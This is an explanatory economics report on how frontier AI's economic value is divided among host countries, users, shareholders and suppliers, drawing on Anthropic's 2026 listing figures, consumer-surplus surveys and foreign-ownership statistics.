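# How much of frontier AI's economic value stays in the country that builds it

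## What does it mean for a country to capture AI's value?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Models such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks in many fields. Only a few companies build such models, and nearly all of them have their headquarters in the United States or China. Some of the value the models create also goes to other countries. For example, a model trained in California may serve a customer in Seoul, run on chips from Taiwan and earn a profit for a pension fund in Oslo.

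Anthropic, for example, is a Delaware corporation with its main office in San Francisco, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). It listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026. According to Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026), Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic at the listing and Google owned 13.4%. Both are American companies, but people and funds in many countries own their shares. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, also bought Anthropic stock at the listing price in a $26 billion private sale, so a foreign company that earns money from making AI chips now has a claim on an AI developer's profits as well.

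Customers are harder to locate. Americans accounted for nearly two-thirds of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026), a Chinese news report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. Yet the company said in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use was outside the United States, as Malay Mail (2025) reported. Both figures can be right because the first measures revenue and the second measures use. About $3.8 billion of the year's $4.6 billion in revenue came from customers who pay by the amount they use, and only $789 million came from subscriptions. A student abroad on a free or cheap plan adds little or nothing to revenue, even if the model helps her a lot.

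### Host countries

A host country is the country where a frontier developer has its headquarters and main research, regardless of who owns the developer or where its data centres are. For example, the United States hosts Anthropic and OpenAI, and China hosts DeepSeek. Britain is a less obvious host because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. The definition leaves out ownership because the owners' share of the gain is one of the things to find out.

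The United States is well ahead on most measures of AI capacity. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, a Federal Reserve note, Haag (2025) estimated that it controlled 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity, with China at 14% and the European Union at 4.8%. The estimate rests on a sample covering only 10–20% of the world total, and Haag warns that the figures for China are unreliable. Haag concludes that American strengths will probably let the country "capitalize on future benefits" from AI. That may well be correct, but the evidence concerns the country's capacity to build and use AI, not how much it gains from doing so. Even the American lead in use is open to doubt. National statistics agencies found that 9.4% of American firms and 19.8% of German firms used AI, though the American survey asked about the previous two weeks and the European one about a whole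 year.

A country that hosts frontier AI has a say over catastrophic risk, the chance that AI contributes to a disaster that kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away people's control over their future. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) reviewed the evidence on the emerging risks of general-purpose AI with the help of more than 100 experts, under a mandate from the nations at the Bletchley AI safety summit. Such a disaster would extend beyond the host's borders, so the size of the host's share of the gain matters.

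### Why revenue, market value and GDP mislead

Revenue, the figure companies announce most readily, is a poor guide to gain because so much of it is spent on costs. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and still made an operating loss of $693 million. Compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run the models, cost it 48% of revenue in the second quarter. That share rose to 58% in the third quarter, according to Dina (2026) in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*. Revenue in that quarter reached $17 billion, but the company returned to an operating loss, as Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. To find out who gained from those sales, one has to trace the payments to suppliers and ask what it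 cost them to deliver.

The revenue figure also depends on accounting conventions. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, Anthropic records the full price as revenue and treats the cloud company's cut as a marketing expense. In 2025 that cut was about 16 cents of each dollar, 金融界 reported. OpenAI told its investors that this practice inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars, and Anthropic replied that it was following established rules. Either way, adding up the revenues of Anthropic, Amazon and Google counts some dollars more than once.

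A company's market value is roughly what investors think its future profits are worth today, plus the cash it already holds. Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion in September 2026 but went public in November at about $1.5 trillion, and the $500 billion difference was never anyone's income. Not all of the $1.5 trillion is new value, either. At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, nearly all of which must have come from investors, given its losses. Some of its expected profit may also come at the expense of other American developers, in which case the country gains less than the shareholders do.

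A company's rising valuation can also appear as a loss in its own accounts and a profit in its investors' accounts. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was a paper adjustment. Convertible notes and similar securities that it had issued to investors had become more valuable, and accounting rules treat the increase as a cost to the issuer. Between January and September, according to Lichtenberg, Amazon's accounts showed a $62.9 billion gain from its stakes in private companies, mostly from Anthropic.

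That leaves the national statistics. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of what people and firms produce inside a country in a given period, whoever owns the firms. Statisticians compile it under the United Nations System of National Accounts, the agreed international standard. Gross national income (GNI) is the sum of the incomes of a country's residents, wherever the income arises. Eurostat's *Glossary:Gross national income (GNI)* (2023) gives the link between them, which amounts to this:

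GNI = GDP + primary income from abroad − primary income paid abroad

Primary income consists mainly of wages, interest and the profits that go to owners. If an American developer runs a data centre in Norway, the data centre's output counts towards Norwegian GDP, but the profit that goes to the parent company counts towards American GNI. Income leaves the United States when a Californian company pays a dividend to a Japanese pension fund, because the dividend counts towards Japanese GNI even though the production behind it is part of American GDP.

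National income is clearly better than GDP for measuring who gains, but it is still inadequate. Neither measure includes rising share prices, so both omit the roughly $260 billion paper gain that Amazon and Google made on Anthropic. Both include wages in full, which matters below. The most serious omission is user surplus, which is what AI is worth to the people and firms that use it minus what they pay. (For households, economists call this consumer surplus.) Someone who would pay $100 a month for a $20 subscription gains $80, which is in no company's revenue and no country's GDP. If competition then cuts the price to $10, the developer's revenue from her halves, so the industry shrinks in current dollars even though her gain rises to $90.

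### The accounting identity

A proper measure has to start from gains and then sort them by where the recipients live:

**National gain = home users' surplus + home-owned profit after tax + tax collected at home + home share of worker and supplier rents + home spillovers**

"Home" means the host country's residents and governments. The capture share is the national gain divided by the worldwide net gain. The worldwide gain is net because AI also causes losses. If a chatbot takes a translation agency's customers, the agency's lost profit reduces the worldwide gain, and it also reduces the national gain if the agency's owners live in the host country.

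Rent here means income above what the same worker or capital would earn in the next best use. Suppose a developer pays an engineer $400,000 a year, and the best job she could find outside frontier AI pays $250,000. She gains $150,000 a year. The other $250,000 is roughly the value of the work she would have done elsewhere, which the rest of the economy now goes without. Ordinary wages therefore do not count in full. If a thousand engineers move from banks to AI companies, the country gains roughly the difference between their new and old salaries.

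The words "outside frontier AI" matter because a rival developer might match her $400,000. She would then gain nothing from working for one rather than the other, but she would still gain $150,000 from the industry's existence. The sums can be large. Anthropic's stock-based pay came to $2.2 billion in the first half of 2026, or about $415,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 staff, on top of their salaries. Some of that is surely rent, but how much depends on what those people would otherwise have been doing, which nobody can observe directly.

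When a developer buys electricity, most of the money covers the cost of generating it, and only the supplier's margin above a normal return is a gain. A chip designer with few competitors may have a much larger margin. Some of that margin goes to tax and some to foreign shareholders, so an estimate has to split a supplier's gain by country, just as it splits a developer's profit. Strictly speaking, the developer's profit should also exclude a normal return on capital. Investors had put $141.1 billion into Anthropic by June 2026, and that money would have earned a return elsewhere.

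"Home-owned" refers to the right to receive profit, which can be separate from control, as it is at Anthropic. Its co-founders control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote through a single special share that carries no economic rights. Its strategic partners hold shares that have no vote but otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary stock, apart from conversion rules. In the identity, Amazon's non-voting shares count in full, as do the founders' ordinary shares, but the special share does not count. Control may still matter a great deal for other reasons, including safety.

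Spillovers are effects on people who are not customers, owners, workers or suppliers. A former employee may use what she learned to start a company in another field, or a university may build on a developer's published research. Harmful spillovers, such as data centres pushing up a town's electricity bills, count as negatives.

The likeliest mistake in applying the identity is to count tax twice. Tax comes out of profit, so anyone who adds the whole profit of home shareholders to the tax that the government collects has included part of the money twice over. Let *P* be profit, *t* the rate at which the home government taxes it, and *f* the fraction of the shares in foreign hands. The government receives *tP*. Home shareholders receive (1 − *f*)(1 − *t*)*P*. Together that makes

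*P* × [1 − *f*(1 − *t*)]

so the only profit that leaves the country is the foreign shareholders' portion of what remains after tax. The formula assumes that all the tax goes to the home government. Where foreign governments tax some of the profit, that part leaves as well.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up and purely illustrative. Suppose frontier AI produces a worldwide net gain of 100 units in some year, with no spillovers. Users receive 70 of these as surplus, and 35% of that surplus goes to users in the host country. Developers make a profit of 20, which the host government taxes at 15%. Foreigners own 25% of the developers' shares. Workers and suppliers earn the remaining 10 as rents, half of which go to those in the host country.

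| | Worldwide | Host country | Abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| User surplus | 70 | 24.5 | 45.5 |
| Tax on profit | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Profit after tax | 17 | 12.75 | 4.25 |
| Worker and supplier rents | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 45.25 | 54.75 |

The host country keeps 45.25 units, a capture share of about 45%. It keeps 20.75 of the 30 units that go to developers, workers, suppliers and the tax office, or 69%, but only 35% of the much larger amount that goes to users. Adding the 3 units of tax to home shareholders' 15 units of pre-tax profit would count some of the tax twice, giving a total of 18 instead of the correct 15.75.

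Changing one input at a time shows how much each affects the host country's total. If its residents owned every share, the total would rise by 4.25 units. Raising the tax rate from 15% to 25% would add only half a unit, because three-quarters of the extra tax would come from the country's own shareholders. Increasing the host's portion of user surplus from 35% to 45% would add 7 units. If competition forced developers to charge less, and 10 units moved from profit to users, the world as a whole would be no worse off, but the host country's total would fall to about 40.9, because it keeps nearly 79% of each unit of profit and only 35% of each unit of user surplus.

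However, the host country's gain can grow even as its share falls. Adding another 100 units of user surplus to the original example, divided between home and abroad as before, lowers the capture share to about 40% but raises the amount the host country receives from 45.25 to 80.25 units.

A country's gain from hosting AI developers is what it receives when the developers are its own, minus what it would receive as a customer of developers elsewhere. If the same developers had their headquarters in another country and sold on the same terms, residents would still enjoy their 24.5 units of user surplus. The gain from hosting is therefore at most 20.75 of the 45.25 units, and less if residents would have owned shares in the foreign developers or worked for them.

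## How much of the benefit goes to users, and where do they live?

In the invented example, users received 70 of the 100 units of gain. Their share was probably larger for most past innovations. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators kept about 2.2% of the total benefit from new technology in the nonfarm American economy between 1948 and 2001. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. If AI follows the same pattern, the host country's capture share will depend mainly on how much of the benefit goes to users who live there.

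### What innovators kept in the past

Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $10 to $8, and competition had held the price at $10. An inventor who could keep the whole saving would still charge about $10. Nordhaus estimated that the typical inventor keeps about 7% of the saving in the first year, so the price falls to $8.14 and the inventor earns 14 cents on each unit. That margin shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the invention and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that it shrinks by 20% a year, which leaves the inventor with 2.6% of the saving after five years and less than 1% after ten.

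The lifetime share comes from comparing present values, meaning what future sums are worth today. Let *α* be the share of the benefit that the innovator keeps at first, *λ* the yearly rate at which that share erodes, *r* the discount rate and *g* the growth rate of the economy. A benefit that starts at $1 a year and grows with the economy has a present value of 1/(*r* − *g*). The innovator's part starts at *α* and also erodes at the rate *λ*, so its present value is *α*/(*r* − *g* + *λ*). Dividing the innovator's part by the whole benefit gives

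**innovator's share = *α* × (*r* − *g*) / (*r* − *g* + *λ*)**

Nordhaus used 7% for *α*, 20% for *λ*, 10% for *r* and 3% for *g*. With these values, the formula gives 0.07 × 0.07 / 0.27, or 1.8%, slightly below his published 2.2%. Rounding may explain the difference, because the eight estimates of *α* in his main results average 8.3%, which would give 2.2%. His alternative estimates put the lifetime share between 1.3% and 3.3%.

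Nobody can observe *α* directly, so Nordhaus inferred it from profit margins. If innovators keep a large part of what they create, margins should be wider when productivity is growing quickly. He tested this in eight ways, which gave values of *α* from 5.9% to 10.4%. He set the erosion rate separately, choosing 20% because it fits the rate at which firms let their patents lapse. If the true rate is 10%, his estimates of *α* fall to between 1.5% and 5.2%. He also tried to model how profits move from year to year, but the results were unusable, apparently because profits and productivity both follow the business cycle. The cycle may have affected his main estimates too.

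Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return for an investment of the same risk, so a laboratory that spends $1 billion on research and earns a normal return has captured nothing. The accounting identity in the previous section also leaves out normal returns. However, Nordhaus measured income from property, so the extra pay of scarce engineers does not count as captured.

The estimate of benefits is also incomplete, because price indexes often miss the value of new products. Counting that value would make the innovators' share even smaller. Nordhaus also compared American productivity with American profits, although American inventions raise productivity abroad and foreign inventions raise it in the United States. He could not tell whether this makes the estimated share too high or too low.

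Frontier AI may not resemble the average innovation. Nordhaus noted that drug companies seem to keep much of the value of new drugs while their patents last, whereas farming has had fast productivity growth without high profits. He expected companies that sell information to keep little of its value, because information costs a lot to produce but little to copy. By the formula, a developer that captured half of the benefit at first would have a lifetime share of only 13% if its share eroded by 20% a year. If fast imitation raised the erosion rate to 50%, an initial share of 7% would become a lifetime share of 0.9%.

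Investors appear to expect Anthropic to do better. It went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, after investors had put in $141 billion by June. If the difference between those figures were 2.2% of the benefit from its work, the total benefit from this one company would have a present value of about $60 trillion. Either investors expect benefits on that scale, or they expect Anthropic to keep a far larger share than innovators usually have, or the price is too high.

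Nordhaus made a similar calculation for the dot-com boom. The value of "new economy" companies rose by nearly $5.8 trillion between 1995 and 2000, but faster innovation justified an increase of only about $410 billion if those companies initially captured 7% of the gains. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus, 2005) extended the estimates to major industries and again found that producers had captured very little.

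### What Americans would accept to give up AI

Nordhaus used productivity statistics to infer how much users gained. This method would miss much of the benefit of AI chatbots, since many people use them without paying. A more direct method is to ask people how much money they would want in exchange for giving them up.

In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) surveyed two online samples of American adults who use generative AI, 1,491 people in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. They recruited both samples through Prolific, a company that supplies survey participants, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. The researchers asked each person one question: would they give up all AI tools "like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, or Copilot" for one month in exchange for a sum chosen at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500?

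The purpose was to measure willingness to accept, which is the smallest payment for which a person would give up a product for a set time. One yes-or-no answer does not reveal anyone's exact figure. Someone who refuses $50 might accept $60 or might hold out for $5,000. But because chance decided who saw which offer, the researchers could compare the groups and see how the share of people who accept rises with the amount. They fitted a smooth curve to the answers:

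**probability of accepting $*p* = Λ(*a* + *b* ln *p*)**

Here Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability, and *a* and *b* are the values that best fit the answers. The median willingness to accept is the offer that half of users would take, or exp(−*a*/*b*). The mean is the area under the curve that shows the share of users who refuse each offer. A user who would hold out for $80 refuses every smaller offer and so contributes $80 to the average. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured the area only up to $500, their highest offer, so a user who would refuse $5,000 counts as $500.

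They then multiplied the mean by twelve months and by the number of users, which they took from census data and a separate survey of AI adoption.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Share of adults aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
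| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2 billion | $172.3 billion |

Willingness to accept already measures what a user gains beyond what she pays, so there is no need to subtract the price of a subscription from these figures. A person who gives up AI for a month also saves the subscription fee and can take that into account when she answers.

A third survey in July 2026 put the surplus at $183 billion a year, 58% more than a year earlier, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracking page, *What is generative AI worth?* Growth had slowed since March, and all of it came from new users, while the average user's valuation had fallen slightly.

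How often people use AI predicted their valuations best. Regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users', after allowing for other differences. Using AI at work added $9.10, and having a paid subscription only $2.90. Users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude did not differ significantly in how much they valued AI, and people who used several tools did not value it more than those who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that typical users may find the tools largely interchangeable.

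If so, most of the American surplus does not depend on any particular developer. So little of the $183 billion would count towards the gain from hosting, provided foreign developers offered equally good tools on similar terms.

### How reliable are these estimates?

The offers were hypothetical, and people often misjudge what they would do for real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that this could bias their results, but they argue that any bias should be much the same in each survey, which would make the growth more trustworthy than the level. People also usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The researchers consider the amount demanded the right measure for something people already have. A survey that asked Americans what they would pay for AI would probably have produced a lower total.

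A bigger problem is that the total depends on a minority of users. In March 2026 the mean valuation was about eleven times the median. If every user had valued AI at the median, the yearly surplus would be about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The total should still be calculated from the mean, because it includes the users with high valuations. But the median shows that half of American users would accept less than the price of a typical subscription to give up every AI tool for a month.

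The $500 cap matters even more than this suggests. The published mean and median imply a fitted curve with *b* at about 0.41. Nearly half of the $124.50 mean comes from the part of that curve between $200 and $500, where the researchers tested only the two end points. Lowering the cap to $200 would cut the mean to about $65 and the yearly surplus to about $90 billion. Raising it to $1,000 would increase them to about $200 and $280 billion, if the curve kept its shape. Without a cap, the mean would be infinite because the curve falls too slowly.

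The cap is conservative, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues say, because 12% of respondents refused even $500 and some of them would surely have wanted much more. But the fitted curve overstates the benefit, because it implies that about 17% of users would refuse $500. A curve with the same median that matched the observed 12% would give a mean of about $100 and a yearly surplus of about $138 billion.

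The growth between the first two surveys is also uncertain. For July 2025 the researchers used a 48% adoption rate from February, but by August the rate had reached 55%. Using the August rate would raise the 2025 surplus to about $133 billion and reduce the growth by March 2026 from 48% to 29%. Nearly all of the remaining growth would then come from higher valuations, not new users. The paper also gives two different medians for 2025, $3.39 and $2.27, though both are far below the 2026 figure.

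People who take online surveys may be keener on AI than other users, and the tools they use give some sign of this. In the March 2026 sample, 81% had used ChatGPT in the past month and 19% had used Claude, or about one Claude user for every four ChatGPT users. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reports a forecast by the research firm Emarketer that 36.6% of American internet users would use ChatGPT in 2026 and 5.4% would use Claude, or about one for every seven. If Claude appeals more to heavy users, the sample may contain too many of them, and heavy users have the highest valuations.

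Other omissions make the estimate too low. The user count leaves out everyone over 64. People may also forget about AI built into search engines and other services when they answer. And losing AI for a year could be more than twelve times as bad as losing it for a month, because people can put some tasks off for a month. But the estimate also leaves out harms such as addiction or loss of expertise, which would lower it.

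Because of these problems, $172 billion is only a rough estimate of the surplus. The answers are consistent with anything from about $90 billion to $280 billion, depending on how one treats the highest valuations.

### How much do developers receive in comparison?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared their result with $14.2 billion, which they describe as the worldwide consumer revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2025. By their figures, American users' surplus in March 2026 was about twelve times that revenue. The surplus for 2025, $116 billion, was about eight times the same year's revenue. The ratio to American revenue alone would be higher, since part of the $14.2 billion came from other countries.

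The $14.2 billion is weaker evidence than a company's accounts because it comes from a forecast that the research firm Gartner published in July 2025, halfway through the year. The forecast also covered spending by "end users", which may include businesses. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a capefearadvisors newsletter that drew on reporting of OpenAI's audited accounts, reports that OpenAI's total revenue for 2025 was $13.07 billion. Adding Anthropic's $4.6 billion gives $17.7 billion for the two companies, including revenue from business customers. Consumer revenue of around $14 billion for all four companies is therefore plausible but not certain.

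Revenue has since grown so much that, at its pace in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic earns as much in 25 days as it did in all of 2025. That pace would bring in about $68 billion a year. American consumer surplus of $183 billion is less than three times that.

This does not mean that developers have captured most of what consumers used to gain. The surplus figures cover only what people gain for themselves, so the comparable revenue is what people pay for themselves, and subscriptions brought in only a small part of Anthropic's revenue in 2025. Even if consumer revenue had tripled since 2025, to about $43 billion worldwide, American consumers' surplus would still be more than four times as large.

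None of these estimates include the surplus of business users, which could be very large. If Anthropic's sales in 2026 had the same mix as in 2025, American businesses would be paying it about $37 billion a year at the third-quarter pace. A company that keeps buying Claude presumably gains more than it pays, but nobody has measured how much more. A surplus of $1 for each dollar spent would come to about $37 billion a year, and a surplus of $5 would come to about $185 billion, as much as the July 2026 estimate for all American consumers and all AI tools.

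Adding the business surplus to the consumer surplus could count some gains twice. Nearly half of the March 2026 survey's respondents used AI for their jobs. A programmer who wants $300 to give up AI for a month may be thinking of the extra hours she would have to work, and her employer may be counting the same hours as its own gain. Businesses also don't necessarily keep their surplus. If an accounting firm and its rivals all cut their costs with AI, competition may force them to lower their fees, passing the gain to their clients.

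Users also received more than they paid for because investors covered developers' losses. *Leaked Anthropic IPO filing reveals $8B operating loss, rapid revenue growth* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025. OpenAI lost $20.9 billion. Together the two companies spent about $47 billion to earn $17.7 billion. Some of the investors' money went to developing future models, so not all of it subsidized users in 2025, but developers as a group captured no profit from that year's gains.

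By the middle of 2026, Anthropic was close to breaking even. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, when the company spent $5.0 billion on computing capacity rented at short notice and high prices. Its profit by Nordhaus's measure, which excludes a normal return on capital, was probably still negative. Anthropic's investors are counting on much larger profits later.

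### Where the users live

On the figures in the previous section, Americans accounted for about a fifth of Claude's consumer use but two-thirds of Anthropic's revenue, so each unit of use in the United States brought in about eight times as much as a unit elsewhere. The true gap is probably smaller, because the revenue came mainly from businesses and the figure for use covered only consumers.

Neither figure is a good guide to the whole industry in 2026. Claude has far fewer users than ChatGPT or Gemini, whose users may be spread differently across the world. The revenue split comes from a year in which Anthropic earned only $4.6 billion, and it may have changed as sales multiplied.

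It is also not always clear which country a sale belongs to. Distributors such as Amazon and Google brought in about 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item about Anthropic's draft prospectus. Many of these distributors' customers work in several countries. An American bank might buy access to Claude through Amazon for programmers in India. The payment would come from the United States, the programmers would use Claude in India, and the savings would go to the bank's owners or its customers.

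For consumers, a simple formula shows what the split of use implies. Let *u* be the home country's share of use, and let *w* be the surplus of an average foreign user divided by the surplus of an average user at home. Then

**home share of consumer surplus = *u* / [*u* + (1 − *u*) × *w*]**

If everyone gains the same amount, *w* is 1 and the home share of the surplus equals the home share of use. If people in poorer countries would accept less money to give up AI, *w* is below 1 and the home share of the surplus is larger. The table applies this to the United States, using the $183 billion estimate for American consumers and assuming that Claude's split of use holds for AI tools in general. The last column shows the result if only 70% of use were foreign.

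| Surplus of a foreign user compared with an American user (*w*) | Foreign surplus, 80% of use abroad | American share, 80% of use abroad | American share, 70% of use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | $732 billion | 20% | 30% |
| One half | $366 billion | 33% | 46% |
| One quarter | $183 billion | 50% | 63% |
| One eighth | $92 billion | 67% | 77% |

When *w* falls from 1 to a quarter, the estimate of foreign surplus falls from $732 billion to $183 billion, and the American share rises from 20% to 50%. Suppose, for illustration, that the average foreign user earns a quarter of what the average American user earns. The first row of the table then counts users equally, and the third weights them fully by income. The second row applies if surplus rises with the square root of income, so that someone with four times the income gains twice as much. The last row matches the split of Anthropic's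 revenue.

Some evidence supports counting users equally. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that Americans' incomes were only weakly linked to how much they valued AI, and the link was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for how people used it. If the same were true across countries, a student in Lagos would gain about as much as a student in Chicago.

But extending the finding that far would be risky. The survey compared Americans with one another, and even the poorer ones have high incomes by world standards. In a country where most people earn less than $500 a month, far fewer than 12% of users would refuse $500 to go without AI for a month. The mean depends heavily on people who refuse the largest offers, so it would probably be much lower there, even if people found AI just as useful.

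A payment of $20 matters more to a poor person than to a rich one, so a poor user who would give up AI for $20 may lose as much wellbeing as an American who would want $100. This is a good reason to count users more equally when measuring how much AI improves people's lives. But the capture share adds users' surplus to profits and taxes, which are in dollars, so the surplus must be in dollars too, and some weighting by income is right. A value of *w* between a quarter and a half seems reasonable. If 80% of use is abroad, that would put the American share of consumer surplus at roughly a third to a half. This is a guess, because nobody has run the same survey in the countries where most of the foreign users live.

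The United States probably gets a larger share of the business surplus than of the consumer surplus. If businesses everywhere gain about the same amount for each dollar they spend, their surplus is divided among countries in proportion to revenue, which would put about two-thirds of it in the United States on Anthropic's 2025 figures. American businesses would then pass some of their gains to foreign customers through lower prices, and foreign businesses would pass some of theirs to American customers.

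Other host countries could keep very different shares of the user surplus. Britain has a small population, so nearly all the users of a model built in London and sold worldwide would live abroad. China has a very large home market, and a Chinese developer that sold mostly to Chinese customers would leave most of the user surplus in China, although users abroad would also benefit.

In the invented example, the host country received 35% of user surplus and kept 45.25 of the 100 units. If it received 20% of user surplus, it would keep 34.75 units, and if it received 50%, it would keep 55.75. That difference of 21 units is about five times what the host would gain by owning all the equity in its developers.

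## Who owns the companies that profit?

The invented example assumed that foreigners own 25% of the host country's AI developers. The true figure for Anthropic is probably between 10% and 25%. Nobody can be more exact, because about half of the company's shares belong to people and funds whose home countries are not public.

### How foreigners come to own AI profits

Most foreign owners hold publicly traded shares, often through an index fund, which holds every company in a stock index in proportion to its market value. A Japanese saver who invests in a fund of large American companies becomes a part-owner of Amazon, and so of Anthropic. If the fund holds 1% of Amazon, it has an indirect claim on about 0.15% of Anthropic's profits.

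Sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for governments, also buy listed shares. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Foreign Portfolio Holdings of U.S. Securities* (2026), foreign governments and other official investors held $2.2 trillion of American equities in June 2025, or 11% of all foreign holdings.

Some of these funds bought shares in AI developers that had not yet listed. GIC, one of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds, led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic that valued it at $380 billion, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. Jaan Tallinn, the Estonian co-founder of Skype, had led a much smaller round of $124 million in 2021. GIC also co-led a round in May 2026 (GIC, 2026). Other foreign investors in that round included Singapore's state-owned Temasek, Abu Dhabi's MGX, the Scottish fund manager Baillie Gifford, and the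 South Korean chip makers Samsung and SK hynix.

Foreign companies can also own American businesses outright, as Germany's Siemens does with its American subsidiary. Statisticians call a foreign stake direct investment if it carries at least 10% of a company's votes, and portfolio investment if it carries less.

### Why estimates range from 18% to 42%

The survey by the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, which covers only portfolio investment, found that foreigners held $19.9 trillion of American equities in June 2025. That was 18.3% of the total, up from 11% in 2009. But *Who's Left to Tax?* (Rosenthal and Mucciolo, 2024) estimated that foreigners already owned 32% of listed American stock and 42% of all American corporate equity at the end of 2022.

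| Estimate | Date | Foreign share | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Treasury | June 2022 | 16.8% | Portfolio holdings, as a share of all equity including fund shares |
| U.S. Treasury | June 2025 | 18.3% | The same |
| Rosenthal and Mucciolo | End of 2022 | 32% | Listed stock, without direct investment |
| Rosenthal and Mucciolo | End of 2022 | 42% | All corporate equity, with direct investment |

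The estimates of 16.8% and 32% differ mostly because they divide by different totals. The Treasury got 16.8% by dividing foreign holdings of $12.2 trillion in June 2022 by $72.6 trillion. That total includes unlisted companies, which have few foreign portfolio investors. It also includes shares in mutual funds, so an Amazon share held by a mutual fund counts once as stock and again as part of the fund.

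Rosenthal and Mucciolo removed this double counting. They started from Federal Reserve totals, subtracted the stock American corporations hold in one another, and assigned the stock held by funds to the funds' investors. They then excluded shares of foreign companies and, for the listed figure, shares of unlisted companies. If foreigners' holdings were still about $12 trillion at the end of 2022, their 32% share would mean a total of about $38 trillion, roughly half of the Treasury's total.

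Direct investment accounts for the rise from 32% to 42%. Suppose Americans and foreigners together own $100 of listed stock, of which foreigners own $32. Adding $17 of subsidiaries owned entirely by foreign companies gives foreigners $49 out of $117, or 42%. It takes more direct investment than this to reach 42% in the actual calculation, which also includes unlisted companies with American owners and counts part of the subsidiaries as American-owned, because some Americans own shares in the foreign parents.

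For Amazon and Google, 32% is a better guide to foreign ownership than 18% or 42%, because both companies are listed and their foreign owners are mostly portfolio investors. The figure has probably risen since 2022. If it grew in proportion to the Treasury's figure, it would have reached about 35% by June 2025.

Financial centres complicate all these estimates. The Cayman Islands, Ireland and Luxembourg together held a quarter of the foreign total in 2025, although the investors in their funds often live elsewhere. If an American university invested in a Cayman hedge fund that owns Amazon stock, the survey would count the stock as foreign-owned. If every Cayman holding belonged to Americans, the Treasury's figure would fall from 18.3% to 16.3%, and the same correction would lower the 32% figure to about 28%.

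### Who owns Anthropic?

The two largest stakes in Anthropic are Amazon's, at 14.6%, and Google's, at 13.4%, according to the final prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) gives slightly higher figures from a preliminary filing that assumed a price of $74 a share. The final price was $83, so Google's latest $10 billion bought fewer shares.

Those percentages and the share count for each stake imply that about 13.25 billion shares were outstanding. The seven co-founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and they sold about 24 million of them in the offering. The table combines these figures with the share sales that Anthropic (2026) announced. It leaves out 147 million extra shares that the banks running the sale bought afterwards,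 which reduce everyone else's percentage by about one part in a hundred.

| Holder | Shares | Part of outstanding stock | Where the final owners live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 1.94 billion | 14.6% | Mostly the United States |
| Google | 1.77 billion | 13.4% | Mostly the United States |
| Seven co-founders | 1.66 billion | 12.5% | Presumably the United States |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 0.85 billion | 6.4% | Depends on who receives its grants |
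| Buyers in the public offering | 0.98 billion | 7.4% | Not public |
| Six other companies in the private sale | 0.19 billion | 1.5% | Mostly the United States |
| GIC | About 0.15 billion | About 1% | Singapore |
| Staff, venture funds and others | About 5.7 billion | About 43% | Mostly not public |

GIC had invested more than $4.5 billion in Anthropic, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to drive blockbuster gains for Iconiq, Spark, GIC* (2026). CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026) reported that the fund plans to keep its stake after the IPO. Although GIC is one of the largest foreign investors, its stake is less than a tenth the size of Amazon's.

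TSMC was the only foreign company in the $26 billion private sale of Anthropic stock. Google bought about $10 billion, AMD $2.5 billion and Broadcom about $1 billion, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). That leaves about $12.5 billion for TSMC, Nvidia, Microsoft and Micron together, so TSMC must have bought less than 1.1% of Anthropic.

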